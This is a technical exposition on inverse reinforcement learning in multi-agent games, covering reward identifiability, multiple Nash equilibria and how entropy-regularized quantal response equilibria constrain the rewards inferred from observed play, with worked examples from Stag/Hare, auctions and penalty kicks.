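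Fu and colleagues made each driver's learned reward independent of what the other does. For driver 1, their method learned a reward of 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight. For driver 2, it learned 0.267 for going straight and −0.233 for swerving. These rewards reproduce the demonstrations perfectly, with a Nash gap of zero. Each driver has a dominant action, so the inferred game has no interaction left in it, although Fu and colleagues describe it as cooperative. If two drivers with driver 2's learned reward met at the crossing, both would go straight and crash.

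The same method did fairly well in Keep-Away, where one player tries to reach a landmark and the other tries to keep it away. Fu and colleagues trained new policies from the learned rewards and estimated how much either player could gain by deviating, which is the Nash gap under another name. The average over ten runs was 0.067, compared with 0.011 for the demonstrators and 41.3 for random play. Yet the first player's average return was −6.50, well below the demonstrators' −3.84. A small Nash gap is compatible with this lower return because it only limits what a player could gain by deviating alone. The estimate could also be too low, because it depends on an optimizer finding the best deviation.

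To test learned rewards against new opponents, Fu and colleagues simulated a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The four bidders' average valuations of the item were 1, 1.33, 1.66 and 2. After learning from their bids, Fu and colleagues lowered the average valuations of bidder 1's three opponents by 1 and let everyone adjust to a new equilibrium, except that bidder 1's copied strategy stayed fixed. The table gives bidder 1's average payoff.

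| How bidder 1 chose its bids | Original opponents | Weaker opponents |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copied strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Inferred reward, neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Inferred reward, unknown valuation only | 0.252 | 0.458 |

Against the weaker opponents, the neural network's reward gave bidder 1 only 79% of the payoff it could get with the true reward, no better than copying. The last method, which started from the auction rules and had to infer only how much bidder 1 valued the item, got 99%. The rules and that value determined the reward for every combination of bids, including those that never occurred in the demonstrations. The improvement therefore came from what Fu and colleagues assumed about the reward.

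They propose a general standard, called player-agnostic rationality, for rewards that should work against new opponents. For every policy the other players might adopt, the best payoff a player can get under the inferred reward must be within ε of the best it can get under the true one. But comparing only the best payoffs isn't enough. In the example of the hunters who enjoy the stalk, if we swap the payoffs of Stag and Hare in hunter 1's reward, hunter 1's best payoff against any partner stays the same. The swapped reward therefore passes with ε = 0, even though hunter 1 now always chooses the wrong animal. A safer test would measure how much the best action under the inferred reward loses under the true reward.

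### Keeping every true equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi's own remedy is a stricter definition of feasibility (Definition 3.5). Under it, a reward profile is feasible if every equilibrium of the true game is also an equilibrium under that profile. Each equilibrium has its own cone of feasible rewards, and the new set is the intersection of these cones.

The printed definition uses strict inequalities, which no mixed equilibrium can satisfy. With weak inequalities, the feasible set can be quite informative. In the original Stag/Hare game, (Stag, Stag) requires d1 ≥ 0, (Hare, Hare) requires d2 ≤ 0, and the mixed equilibrium requires d2 = −2·d1. No single condition is enough, but together they fix the ratio of d1 to d2 and rule out the wrong signs. Unless both are zero, only their scale remains unknown.

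The stronger definition also excludes the inferred reward in the four-state game, since (a2, a2) is no longer an equilibrium under that reward. It doesn't help with the hunters who enjoy the stalk. Their true game has only one equilibrium, (Stag, Stag), and the inferred reward with d2 = −1 preserves it, so the definition still allows that reward even though it adds an equilibrium at (Hare, Hare).

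The definition requires the true equilibria to be among the inferred ones. To guarantee a Nash gap of zero whichever equilibrium the new team finds, the observer needs the reverse, that every inferred equilibrium is a true one. For each joint policy that isn't a true equilibrium, at least one player must then gain by deviating under the inferred rewards. Because this could be any of the players, the rewards that meet the condition don't generally form a convex set, so a linear program can't search them directly.

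The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because an observer who doesn't know the rewards usually can't list all the true equilibria. Freihaut and Ramponi add that computing even one equilibrium of a general-sum game is intractable, so they don't regard the definition as a complete solution.

### When the observer doesn't know which equilibrium was played

So far, the observer has known the experts' joint policy. Now suppose the observer has only hunter 1's records, in which hunter 1 always played Stag. If the partner played Stag with probability q, hunter 1's reward must satisfy q·d1 + (1 − q)·d2 ≥ 0, but the observer doesn't know q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The observer has to keep every reward that satisfies the inequality for at least one value of q, so the feasible set is the union of the feasible sets for all values of q.

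This union contains every reward except those for which d1 and d2 are both negative. It isn't convex. For example, it contains a reward with d1 = 1 and d2 = −3 and one with d1 = −3 and d2 = 1, but not their average, which has d1 = d2 = −1.

Economists have long dealt with this problem when they estimate games from data. Suppose two firms decide whether to enter a market. Firm i makes a profit of xᵢ − uᵢ if it enters alone and xᵢ − δᵢ − uᵢ if its rival also enters. The economist can see xᵢ, perhaps the size of the firm's existing business nearby, but only the firms can see the cost uᵢ. The economist wants to estimate δᵢ > 0, the loss from competition. If each uᵢ lies between xᵢ − δᵢ and xᵢ, each firm would enter alone but not alongside the other. The game then has two pure equilibria, one with only firm 1 in the market and one with only firm 2.

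Let M be the probability that the costs fall in this range, and L the probability that firm 1 entering alone is the only equilibrium. If we leave mixed equilibria aside, the model implies

L ≤ P(only firm 1 enters) ≤ L + M

The exact value depends on how often firm 1 is the one that enters when either could. Each possible frequency gives a set of parameter values that fit the data, and the economist again cannot narrow the parameters beyond the union of these sets.

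Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls this kind of model incomplete because it allows more than one outcome for the same values of x and u. He distinguishes it from an incoherent model, which has no consistent outcome for some values. He also shows that the parameters of an incomplete model can be identified, and gives an estimator whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

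Variation in the x values helps a lot here. In markets where x₂ is so low that firm 2 would almost never enter, firm 1 faces an ordinary single-agent decision, so it hardly matters which equilibrium the firms choose. The hunters' records contain no such variation, so their union stays large.

According to *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022), multiple equilibria usually leave the parameters only partially identified. An economist can "complete" the model by assuming a rule for choosing among the equilibria, or an order of moves. For instance, if firm 1 always moves first, it enters whenever either firm could enter alone, and the probability that it enters alone is exactly L + M. The union shrinks to a single set, but that set may not contain the true parameters if the assumption is wrong. If firm 2 in fact often moves first, the economist would have to attribute its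 solo entries to low costs for firm 2 or high costs for firm 1.

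## When an entropy bonus makes the equilibrium unique

Freihaut and Ramponi's second remedy changes the assumption about the players instead of the definition of feasibility. They suppose that each player gets a bonus for randomizing, and state that the resulting game has a unique equilibrium. If so, the demonstrators must have been in that equilibrium, and a new team with the right rewards would end up in it too. In some games any positive bonus makes the equilibrium unique, but others need a bonus so large that the players act almost at random.

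### From the bonus to the logit response

The entropy of a policy μ is H(μ) = −Σ_a μ(a) log μ(a). It is zero when the player always takes the same action and largest when all k actions are equally likely, where it equals log k, or about 0.69 for two actions. In an entropy-regularized one-shot game, player 1 chooses μ to maximize

Σ_a μ(a) u(a) + λ H(μ)

where u(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the opponent's policy, and λ > 0 is the temperature. Shifting a little probability from action a′ to action a changes this objective at the rate

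[u(a) − λ log μ(a)] − [u(a′) − λ log μ(a′)]

At the maximum the rate must be zero for every pair of actions, so u(a) − λ log μ(a) is the same for all of them. Solving for μ gives the logit response:

μ(a) = exp(u(a)/λ) / Σ_a′ exp(u(a′)/λ)

The objective is strictly concave, so the best response is unique. It gives every action positive probability, because the marginal entropy bonus from making an action more likely grows without bound as that action's probability approaches zero.

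In the original Stag/Hare game, suppose the partner hunts stag 90% of the time. Stag is then better than Hare by 0.9·1 + 0.1·(−2) = 0.7. The logit response is to hunt stag 52% of the time at λ = 10, 67% at λ = 1 and 99.9% at λ = 0.1. The temperature is in the same units as the payoffs, so doubling both changes nothing. (Economists often use the precision instead, which is 1/λ.)

A player who gets no bonus but misjudges payoffs can behave exactly the same way. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, add an independent random error to the payoff of each action and let the player choose the action that then looks best. If the errors follow an extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities again follow the logit formula.

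### Quantal response equilibrium

A logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a joint policy in which every player gives a logit response to the others' policies. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced QREs, for logit and other kinds of error, and proved that one always exists. The logit QREs of a game are the Nash equilibria of the same game with entropy bonuses, weighted by λ, added to the players' rewards. As λ falls to zero, the logit QREs approach Nash equilibria of the original game, but they may not approach every one.

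In the Stag/Hare game with λ = 1, the only QRE is for both hunters to hunt stag about 20% of the time. When a hunter's partner hunts stag that rarely, the expected payoff of Stag is 1.4 lower than that of Hare, and the logit response to that gap is to choose Stag about 20% of the time.

In a Markov game, the players also care about the rewards and bonuses they will collect later. For player 1, let

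Q̄(s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) [R(s, a, b) + γ (PV)(s, a, b)]

be the payoff of action a averaged over the opponent's policy ν. (Freihaut and Ramponi's main text leaves out the γ, but their appendix includes it.) The equilibrium policy is the logit response to Q̄ in each state, and V is the soft value function:

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q̄(s, a)/λ)

This replaces the maximum over actions in an ordinary optimal value function and exceeds that maximum by at most λ log k, the largest possible bonus in one period.

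*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) gives an older extension to games with several moves, which treats each decision as if a separate agent made it. Those agents respond to the game's own payoffs, with no entropy bonuses added for later decisions, and this difference affects whether the equilibrium is unique.

### Opposed interests: one equilibrium at every temperature

Suppose a two-player one-shot game has two QREs, (μ, ν) and (μ′, ν′). In each of them, u(a) − λ log μ(a) is the same for all of player 1's actions. Subtracting one equilibrium's condition from the other's and weighting each action by μ(a) − μ′(a), which sums to zero, gives

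(μ − μ′)ᵀ R₁ (ν − ν′) = λ J(μ, μ′)

where J(μ, μ′) = Σ_a (μ(a) − μ′(a))(log μ(a) − log μ′(a)). Both factors in each term have the same sign, so J is positive unless the two policies are identical. Adding the same equation for player 2 gives

(μ − μ′)ᵀ (R₁ + R₂) (ν − ν′) = λ [J(μ, μ′) + J(ν, ν′)]

In a zero-sum game R₁ + R₂ = 0, so the left side is zero and the two equilibria must be the same. This holds for any λ > 0. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same equilibrium as a saddle point. Player 1 chooses μ to maximize an objective that is concave in μ, and player 2 chooses ν to minimize the same objective, which is convex in ν. The entropy bonuses make the objective strictly concave in μ and strictly convex in ν, so there cannot be a second saddle point.

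Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, extend the result to networks. Each pair of connected players plays its own two-player game, and each player uses the same policy in all of its games. The players' total payoffs, each multiplied by a fixed positive weight, always sum to zero. Such a network has exactly one QRE if every player's temperature is positive. Leonardos and colleagues also prove that smooth Q-learning, a standard model of learning, converges to this QRE exponentially fast from any starting point where every action has positive probability.

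One simulation had seven players in a row, plus a player with a fixed action at each end. Each of the seven wants to match the next player and mismatch the previous one. Without entropy bonuses, there are infinitely many Nash equilibria because the even-numbered players are indifferent between their two actions. In 100 runs of this version, those players settled on a different mixture every time. When all seven players had an entropy bonus (a positive temperature), every run reached the same equilibrium. When only players 1 to 3 had the bonus, players 4 and 6 still did not reach a unique outcome.

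Freihaut and Ramponi cite this paper for uniqueness. Its theorem covers one-shot games whose weighted payoffs cancel, but they study general-sum games with many states.

Uniqueness extends to zero-sum Markov games if each player's bonus is also subtracted from the opponent's reward. Player 1 then maximizes the discounted total of R + λH(μ) − λH(ν), and player 2 minimizes it. For any guess V of the next states' values, each state becomes a one-shot zero-sum game with a single equilibrium and a single value. If two guesses differ by at most ε, the payoffs in these one-shot games differ by at most γε, and so do their values. Computing new values from a guess is therefore a contraction. Only one V is unchanged by this computation, and it determines the equilibrium in every state.

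### Shared interests: several equilibria

Now suppose that two players each get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If the opponent chooses the first action with probability q, that action is better than the other by 2q − 1, so the logit response p satisfies

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2q − 1)/λ))

The response rises with q, so p and q must be equal in equilibrium: if p were larger than q, player 2 would be responding to the larger probability and would have to choose the first action more often than player 1. Writing x = 2p − 1 turns the condition into

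x = tanh(x/(2λ))

One solution is always x = 0, where both players choose at random. The curve on the right-hand side has slope 1/(2λ) at that point and flattens out in both directions. If λ is at least 1/2, the slope is at most 1 and there is no other solution. If λ is below 1/2, the curve is steeper than the line x at 0 and crosses it once more on each side. At λ = 0.25, the three equilibria have p ≈ 0.021, 0.5 and 0.979. The players match 96% of the time in the outer two and half the time in the middle one.

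A one-shot game is a Markov game with a single state, so this is a counterexample to the claim that every entropy-regularized Markov game has a unique QRE. Researchers already knew that a game can have several QREs. Goeree and colleagues' introduction to the subject includes a figure of the three equilibria of a similar game, in which two players choose between high and low effort.

With several states, the entropy bonus can give players something to coordinate on. In Freihaut and Ramponi's definition, each player's payoff includes its own bonus, but the opponent's bonus is not subtracted. In a one-shot game this makes no difference, because player 1 cannot influence H(ν). In a Markov game, both players may want to reach a state where they can randomize more.

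For example, let all rewards be zero, so the game is zero-sum. Each player chooses left or right. If they match, they move to a state where each has two interchangeable actions in every later period, and if they don't, to a state where each has only one. With γ = 0.9, matching is worth 0.9·0.69λ/(1 − 0.9), or about 6.2λ, to each player. The first move is then the matching game with a prize of 6.2λ instead of 1. Its equilibrium is unique only if λ is at least half the prize, or 3.1λ, which is impossible. The game therefore has three equilibria at every temperature λ, because raising λ raises the prize in proportion. If the other player's entropy bonus were subtracted from each player's payoff, the prize would be zero and the equilibrium would be unique.

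An entropy bonus can even add equilibria to a game that has only one without it. Harris, McCallum and Harré report this in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* for games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is better whatever the other player does. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 13 and a lone cooperator gets 0.99. Cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's payoff by 10 if the other cooperates, but by only 0.01 if the other defects.

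At λ = 0.1 there is a QRE in which each player cooperates about 3% of the time. In a second QRE, player 1 cooperates 47.5% of the time and player 2 almost never does. Player 1 is nearly indifferent because it loses only 0.01 by cooperating, which is small compared with the temperature, while player 2 would lose about 4.8 on average. The third QRE is the same with the players swapped.

### How high the temperature must be

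A high enough temperature makes the QRE of any one-shot game unique. For two players, we can derive a sufficient temperature from how strongly each player reacts to the other. Let D be the most that the payoff of a single action can change when the opponent switches actions. In the matching game, D = 1.

Suppose player 2 shifts a small probability t from some actions to others. Each of player 1's expected payoffs u(a) then changes by some amount Δ(a) between −tD and tD. By the logit formula, μ(a) changes by about μ(a)(Δ(a) − m)/λ, where m is the average of Δ under μ. The total probability that player 1 shifts is half the sum of the absolute changes:

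(1/(2λ)) Σ_a μ(a) |Δ(a) − m|

Numbers between −tD and tD differ from their mean by at most tD on average, so player 1 shifts by at most tD/(2λ). The same bound holds for large shifts because they are made up of small ones.

If λ > D/2 for both players, a change in one player's policy causes a smaller change in the other's. There can't then be two different QREs, because each player's policies would have to differ between them by less than the other player's, which is impossible. In the matching game the condition is λ > 1/2, and the extra equilibria disappear exactly at λ = 1/2, so no smaller multiple of D would guarantee uniqueness in all games.

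In other games the condition can be much stricter than necessary. In the Stag/Hare game, the payoff of Stag ranges from 0 to 4, so the condition is λ > 2, but the QRE is already unique for λ above about 0.32. An observer can check the condition on the inferred rewards, and this is the check that matters when a new team will use those rewards. Whether the demonstrators' own equilibrium was unique depends on the true rewards.

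Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, give the condition λ > δ(N − 1) for any number of players N, where δ is the most that any action's payoff can change when one opponent switches actions. With two players, δ equals D, so their condition requires twice the temperature derived above. They also prove that smooth Q-learning converges to the unique equilibrium.

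For each player, the factor N − 1 counts all the others, even those that may not affect that player. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) gives conditions that allow lower temperatures for players with weaker connections to the rest of a network. Melo's *On the uniqueness of quantal response equilibria* (2022) also covers network games, along with choice models beyond the logit, such as the nested logit, which groups similar actions.

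In Markov games the required temperature can be far higher, because a single choice can affect rewards in every later period. Suppose players who match today get 1 today and 1 in each later period, whatever they do then, while players who fail to match get 0 forever. The total discounted reward for matching is 1/(1−γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9, so the equilibrium is unique only if λ is at least 5.

At λ = 5, players barely respond to ordinary rewards. A player choosing between rewards of 1 and 0, with no later consequences, picks the 1 only 55% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the required temperature is 50, and the player picks the 1 only 50.5% of the time.

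The four-state game that Freihaut and Ramponi use to show the harm from multiple equilibria has the same structure. With γ = 0.9, it has several QREs until λ reaches about 5.75. At that temperature, player 1 chooses a1 about 51% of the time and player 2 about 49%. They match only half the time, and each player's expected total reward is about 5.7, compared with 11 or 12 in either pure equilibrium.

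We can also derive a temperature that is always high enough for two players, provided that each player has the same number of actions in every state. Let all rewards lie in an interval of width r. A player can always choose uniformly and collect the full bonus in every period, so soft values differ between states by at most r/(1−γ), however high the temperature is. This means that the opponent's current action can change a player's payoff by at most r + γr/(1−γ) = r/(1−γ). A change in the opponent's policy also changes the values of later states, which adds up to another factor of 1/(1−γ). The contraction argument then gives

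λ > r / (2(1−γ)²)

With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is λ > 50. No action can then be more than about 1.22 times as likely as another in the same state, so a player with two actions never chooses either more than 55% of the time, even when the choice affects all future rewards. Many games will have a unique equilibrium at much lower temperatures, but this bound doesn't guarantee it.

### Following one equilibrium as the temperature falls

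To get a single prediction at a low temperature λ, researchers can start at a very high temperature, where the only QRE is close to uniform play, and follow that equilibrium as λ falls. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost all games this path leads to one particular Nash equilibrium. According to *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024), the number of QREs at a given temperature is almost always odd. Those that are not on the path from uniform play lie on separate curves, each connecting two Nash equilibria.

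Turocy's *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (2005) showed how to trace these curves numerically, and the game theory software Gambit uses the method. The method takes small steps along the curve instead of lowering λ by a fixed amount, because a curve can turn back towards higher temperatures before it continues down. Each step requires computing how every action's probability affects the expected payoff of every other action, and Bland and Turocy report that computing these payoffs takes most of the running time. Hou (2026), in *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, calls the computation generally intractable in games where players move in sequence, and proposes a more compact form.

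The path leads to a single equilibrium, but the others still exist. The table gives the probability of Stag, which is the same for both hunters, in every QRE of the original Stag/Hare game.

| Temperature λ | On the path from uniform play | Other equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.486 | none |
| 1 | 0.196 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.815 and 0.938 |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.765 and 0.976 |

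Suppose the demonstrators have λ = 0.25 and hunt stag 97.6% of the time. An observer infers their rewards and temperature perfectly, and a new team computes an equilibrium from these by following the path. Both teams play a QRE of the same game, but the new hunters will almost always hunt hare and get about 2 a morning, while the demonstrators got 3.9.

The path leads to hare because Hare is the better reply to a partner who chooses at random. In games like this one, Hare is called the risk-dominant equilibrium, and Turocy proved that the path reaches the risk-dominant equilibrium under a monotonicity condition. In Goeree and colleagues' effort game, high effort gains 0.6 if the partner also makes a high effort and loses 0.4 otherwise, so it is the better reply to a random partner and the path leads there. (They write that with enough noise the only equilibrium left has a probability of high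 effort below one half, but with these payoffs it is above one half.)

When neither pure equilibrium has this advantage, the path can end at an equilibrium that is worse than both. In the matching game, the path stays at p = 0.5 at every temperature. In the four-state game, the two players' positions mirror each other, and the path ends at the mixed equilibrium, where player 1 chooses a1 with probability 12/23 and player 2 with probability 11/23. The players then fail to match about half the time, although the Nash gap is zero.

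The result also depends on how the modeller lists the actions. Suppose hunters can take any of three trails to hunt stag, and they succeed whenever both hunt stag, whichever trails they take. If the modeller lists each trail as a separate action, uniform play means hunting stag three-quarters of the time. Hunting stag is the better reply to that, so the path now leads to both hunters hunting stag, even though the payoffs have not changed.

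## Rewards consistent with an entropy-regularized equilibrium

The logit response links each action's probability to its payoff, whether or not the equilibrium is unique. An observer who knows the temperature can therefore use the probabilities to learn about the rewards.

### Inverting the logit formula

In a quantal response equilibrium, player 1's policy in state s is

μ(a | s) = exp(Q̄(s, a)/λ) / Σ_a′ exp(Q̄(s, a′)/λ)

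By the definition of the soft value function, the denominator equals exp(V(s)/λ). Taking logarithms and multiplying by λ gives

Q̄(s, a) = λ log μ(a | s) + V(s)

Q̄ is the sum of the reward now and the discounted value later, both averaged over player 2's policy ν. If we move the later value to the right-hand side, we get

Σ_b ν(b | s) R(s, a, b) = λ log μ(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P^ν(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

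The left-hand side is player 1's average reward for action a. An observer who knows the policies, the transition probabilities and λ can compute everything on the right-hand side except V.

We can choose any function V and define the average reward by this equation. The average reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state is then λ log μ(a | s) + V(s). Putting this into the definition of the soft value function gives V(s) + λ log Σ_a μ(a | s), which equals V(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So V satisfies the definition of the soft value function for this reward. Since γ is below 1, no other function does, and the logit response to V is μ. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved this for single agents in 2021, and Freihaut and Ramponi extend it to games by treating player 2's policy as part of player 1's environment.

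The term −λ log μ(a | s) appears where the formula for a reward-maximizing agent has the unknown shortfall A, and the observer knows this term for every action. At λ = 0.5, the term is 2.3 for an action with probability 1% and 0.005 for one with probability 99%.

To get from average rewards to the rewards themselves, Freihaut and Ramponi solve the equation for a single entry of the table (Lemma 3.6):

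R(s, a, b) = [λ log μ(a | s) + V(s) − γ(P^νV)(s, a) − Σ_{b′≠b} ν(b′ | s) R(s, a, b′)] / ν(b | s)

The observer can choose V freely, along with the rewards against every opponent action except one, b. The equation then determines the reward against b. This requires dividing by ν(b | s), which is never zero because every action has positive probability. But if the opponent rarely plays b, the resulting reward can be very large. In their appendix, Freihaut and Ramponi require the freely chosen rewards to stay within a bound. An observer who wants the whole reward table within that bound has to check the last reward separately.

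### How much remains free

Player 1's reward table has |S||A||B| entries. The equation fixes |S||A| averages of them, up to the |S| free numbers in V, so it amounts to |S|(|A| − 1) conditions. That leaves

|S||A|(|B| − 1) + |S|

free directions for player 1, and a similar number for player 2.

In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) reach the same count from economics. They study firms whose payoffs include private random shocks, which can produce the same logit choices as an entropy bonus. In their smallest example, with two states and two actions for each firm, the observed choices give two equations for eight payoffs, leaving six free directions.

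With 10 states and two players who have 5 actions each, the three kinds of observation compare as follows.

| Observed play | Conditions on one player's 250 rewards | Feasible set | Is the scale of the rewards known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Nash equilibrium | 40 inequalities | 250-dimensional cone | No |
| Nash equilibrium in which players use every action | 40 equations | 210-dimensional subspace through zero | No |
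| QRE with known λ | 40 equations | 210-dimensional set, normally not through zero | Yes, unless the zero reward also fits |

The large change, from inequalities to equations, occurs between the first two rows and does not depend on entropy. Players always use every action in a QRE, which a Nash equilibrium does not guarantee.

The entropy bonus changes the right-hand side of the equations from zero to λ log(μ(a)/μ(a′)), so player 1's own action frequencies determine the size of the payoff differences between player 1's actions. The new equations also usually rule out the zero reward. The zero reward fits every Nash equilibrium, as Barbara and colleagues note, but in a one-shot entropy-regularized game it fits only players who choose uniformly at random.

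A one-shot game has |A|(|B| − 1) + 1 free directions. Of these, |B| only add a constant to all of player 1's payoffs against one of the opponent's actions, which affects how well off player 1 is but never what player 1 should do. The other (|A| − 1)(|B| − 1) directions change how player 1 would respond to a different opponent. The hunters' game has one direction of this kind, which trades d1 off against d2.

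### The inversion doesn't need a unique equilibrium

The derivation uses only the fact that μ is the logit response to ν, which is true in every QRE, so it doesn't require the equilibrium to be unique. If the hunters' game has three QREs, their true rewards satisfy the equation whichever of the three they are in. Liu and Lin likewise take the rival's policy as given and ask what one firm's choices against it reveal about that firm.

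Papers on the subject often fail to distinguish the two properties. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which tries to recover an unknown temperature along with the rewards, introduces entropy regularization to get around the identification problem and presents a unique equilibrium as the result. Freihaut and Ramponi argue that QREs are more informative because the players explore more of the game and because the equilibrium selection problem goes away, but only the greater exploration explains the sharper feasible set.

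Uniqueness matters only later, when someone solves the recovered game to predict behaviour or to train a new team.

### Three games behind the same observation

Suppose both hunters play Stag with probability 0.9, and λ = 0.5. The payoff difference between Stag and Hare must then be 0.5·log(0.9/0.1), so for each hunter

0.9·d1 + 0.1·d2 = 1.099

This is one equation with two unknowns. The table shows three solutions, assuming that both hunters have the same d1 and d2. The last two columns give the probability that a hunter with these rewards would play Stag against a partner who always plays the same action.

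| d1 | d2 | Pure Nash equilibria | QREs other than (0.9, 0.9), as the two hunters' probabilities of Stag | Stag if partner always hunts stag | Stag if partner always hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −2.51 | Both hunt stag, or both hunt hare | (0.80, 0.80) and (0.007, 0.007) | 95% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.49 | Both hunt stag | (0.97, 0.80) and (0.80, 0.97) | 73% | almost 100% |
| −0.5 | 15.49 | One hunts stag and the other hare | (1.00, 0.27) and (0.27, 1.00) | 27% | almost 100% |

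With the first pair, the hunters play a coordination game. With the second, Stag is dominant. With the third, Hare is the better reply to a partner who hunts stag. The hunters then choose Stag often only because they would gain so much from it on the few mornings when their partner hunts hare.

The equation holds in all three games, but each game has three QREs at this temperature, even the one with a dominant action. A new team that solved any of these games could therefore reach an equilibrium that the original hunters never played. In the first game, the new team might hunt stag on fewer than 1% of mornings.

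A bound on the rewards rules out some of these possibilities. If every reward is between −2 and 2, d1 and d2 must be between −4 and 4. That excludes the second and third pairs and confines d1 to values between 0.78 and 1.67, so the observer learns that Stag is the better reply to Stag. But d2 can still take any value in its range. For example, d1 = 1 and d2 = 1.99 satisfy both the equation and the bound, and Stag is dominant with these values too. The observer therefore can't tell a coordination game from one with a dominant action, which is also the case after seeing a pure Nash equilibrium.

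What the observer does learn is mostly about the partner's usual action. In the original Stag/Hare game at λ = 0.5, the hunters play Stag only 2% of the time, and the equation becomes

0.02·d1 + 0.98·d2 = −1.94

With the same bound, d2 must lie between −2.06 and −1.90, close to its true value of −2, while d1 can be anything from −4 to 4. (Subtracting 2 from every payoff in the original game brings them all within the bound.) Observing the pure Nash equilibrium in which both players hunt hare would have shown only that d2 is not positive.

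### The simulation comparing QRE and Nash observations

Freihaut and Ramponi repeated their simulation of the four-state game with demonstrators playing a QRE instead of a Nash equilibrium, looking only at the choice between a1 and a2 in the first state. They counted new pure Nash equilibria and also measured the correlation between the inferred and true rewards. They report that, over 10,000 repetitions, the rewards inferred from QRE observations produced no new pure equilibria and had significantly higher correlations with the true rewards than those inferred from Nash observations. They don't state the temperature or how the algorithm chose among the feasible rewards.

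Both of these matter because the QRE equations alone don't exclude new pure equilibria. Let d1 and d2 now be a player's gain from choosing a1 over a2 when the other player chooses a1 and a2, respectively. The mismatch (a1, a2) is a strict equilibrium of the inferred game if player 1's d2 is positive and player 2's d1 is negative. Each player's rewards only have to satisfy one equation in d1 and d2, with a positive weight on both, so the observer can choose any d2 for player 1 and any d1 for player 2, then adjust each player's other difference to fit. Unless the rewards are tightly bounded, some feasible rewards therefore make the mismatch a strict equilibrium. If the observer instead sees (a1, a1) as a pure Nash equilibrium, a new pure equilibrium in this game requires an exact tie.

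An algorithm can even run into the problem by following a sensible rule. Liao and colleagues suggest that when many rewards fit a zero-sum game, a natural choice is the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares. Suppose we apply this rule to the simulated game, counting only the rewards in the first state. At λ = 2 the game has a single QRE, where player 1 chooses a1 54% of the time and player 2 chooses it 46% of the time. Player 1's rewards must satisfy

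0.46·d1 + 0.54·d2 = 0.31

and the smallest rewards that do so have d1 = 0.28 and d2 = 0.33. Both are positive, so a1 becomes a dominant action for player 1. By the same calculation, a2 becomes dominant for player 2. The only pure equilibrium of the inferred game is the mismatch (a1, a2), where both players get zero in the true game. This happens even though the demonstrators' QRE was unique, they used every action, and the observer knew their policies exactly.

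The same rule can work well at a low temperature. If the demonstrators are in a QRE where both nearly always choose a1, the smallest rewards make a1 dominant for both players, and no new pure equilibrium appears. The simulation shows that observing a QRE can avoid the new equilibria in one two-action game, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with other temperatures or selection rules.

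Correlation with the true rewards is also a poor measure of how well an algorithm recovers rewards in a game. Adding 5 to both of player 1's payoffs in the Hare column of the original Stag/Hare game changes none of player 1's choices when the game is played once, yet the correlation between the old and new payoffs is −0.43. A high correlation may depend largely on how the algorithm fills in numbers that cannot be inferred from the players' behaviour.

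Freihaut and Ramponi cite independent support for the general idea. They report that Wu and colleagues (2022) showed that an observer learns more from QRE play than from Nash play in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds.

### Zero-sum games with linear features

In a zero-sum game, both players' behaviour gives information about the same payoff table. If player 1 has m actions and player 2 has n, a one-shot game has mn payoffs, and the two policies give (m − 1) + (n − 1) = m + n − 2 equations. With 5 actions each, that is 8 equations for 25 payoffs. A penalty kick, where the kicker and the goalkeeper each choose left or right, has four payoffs and two equations. If both players choose left exactly half the time, the payoffs could all be zero, or the players could be competing for arbitrarily high stakes.

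Liao and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that a few parameters generate the table. Each joint action has a known list of d features, φ(a, b), and the payoff to player 1 is their weighted sum φ(a, b)·θ. The observer has to find the weights θ. Since the QRE conditions are linear in the payoffs, they are also linear in θ:

Σ_b ν(b) [φ(a, b) − φ(1, b)]·θ = λ log(μ(a)/μ(1)) for each a other than 1

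Σ_a μ(a) [φ(a, b) − φ(a, 1)]·θ = −λ log(ν(b)/ν(1)) for each b other than 1

Action 1 is the reference action for each player. The second line has a minus sign because player 2 wants the payoff to be low. Liao and colleagues, who write the equations with η = 1/λ, prove that θ is unique if and only if the matrix that multiplies it has rank d, which requires d to be at most m + n − 2.

For the penalty kick, suppose the kicker gains θ1 from shooting left, which may be the stronger side, and θ2 if the keeper dives the wrong way. If the kicker shoots left with probability p and the keeper dives to that side with probability q, the equations are

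θ1 + (1 − 2q)·θ2 = λ log(p/(1 − p))

(2p − 1)·θ2 = λ log(q/(1 − q))

When p is not ½, the rank is 2 and both weights have a unique solution. For instance, λ = 0.5, p = 0.6 and q = 0.7 give θ1 = 1.05 and θ2 = 2.12. When p is ½, the keeper is indifferent between diving left and right for any θ2, so the second equation does not constrain θ2. The rank condition therefore depends on the observed play as well as the features.

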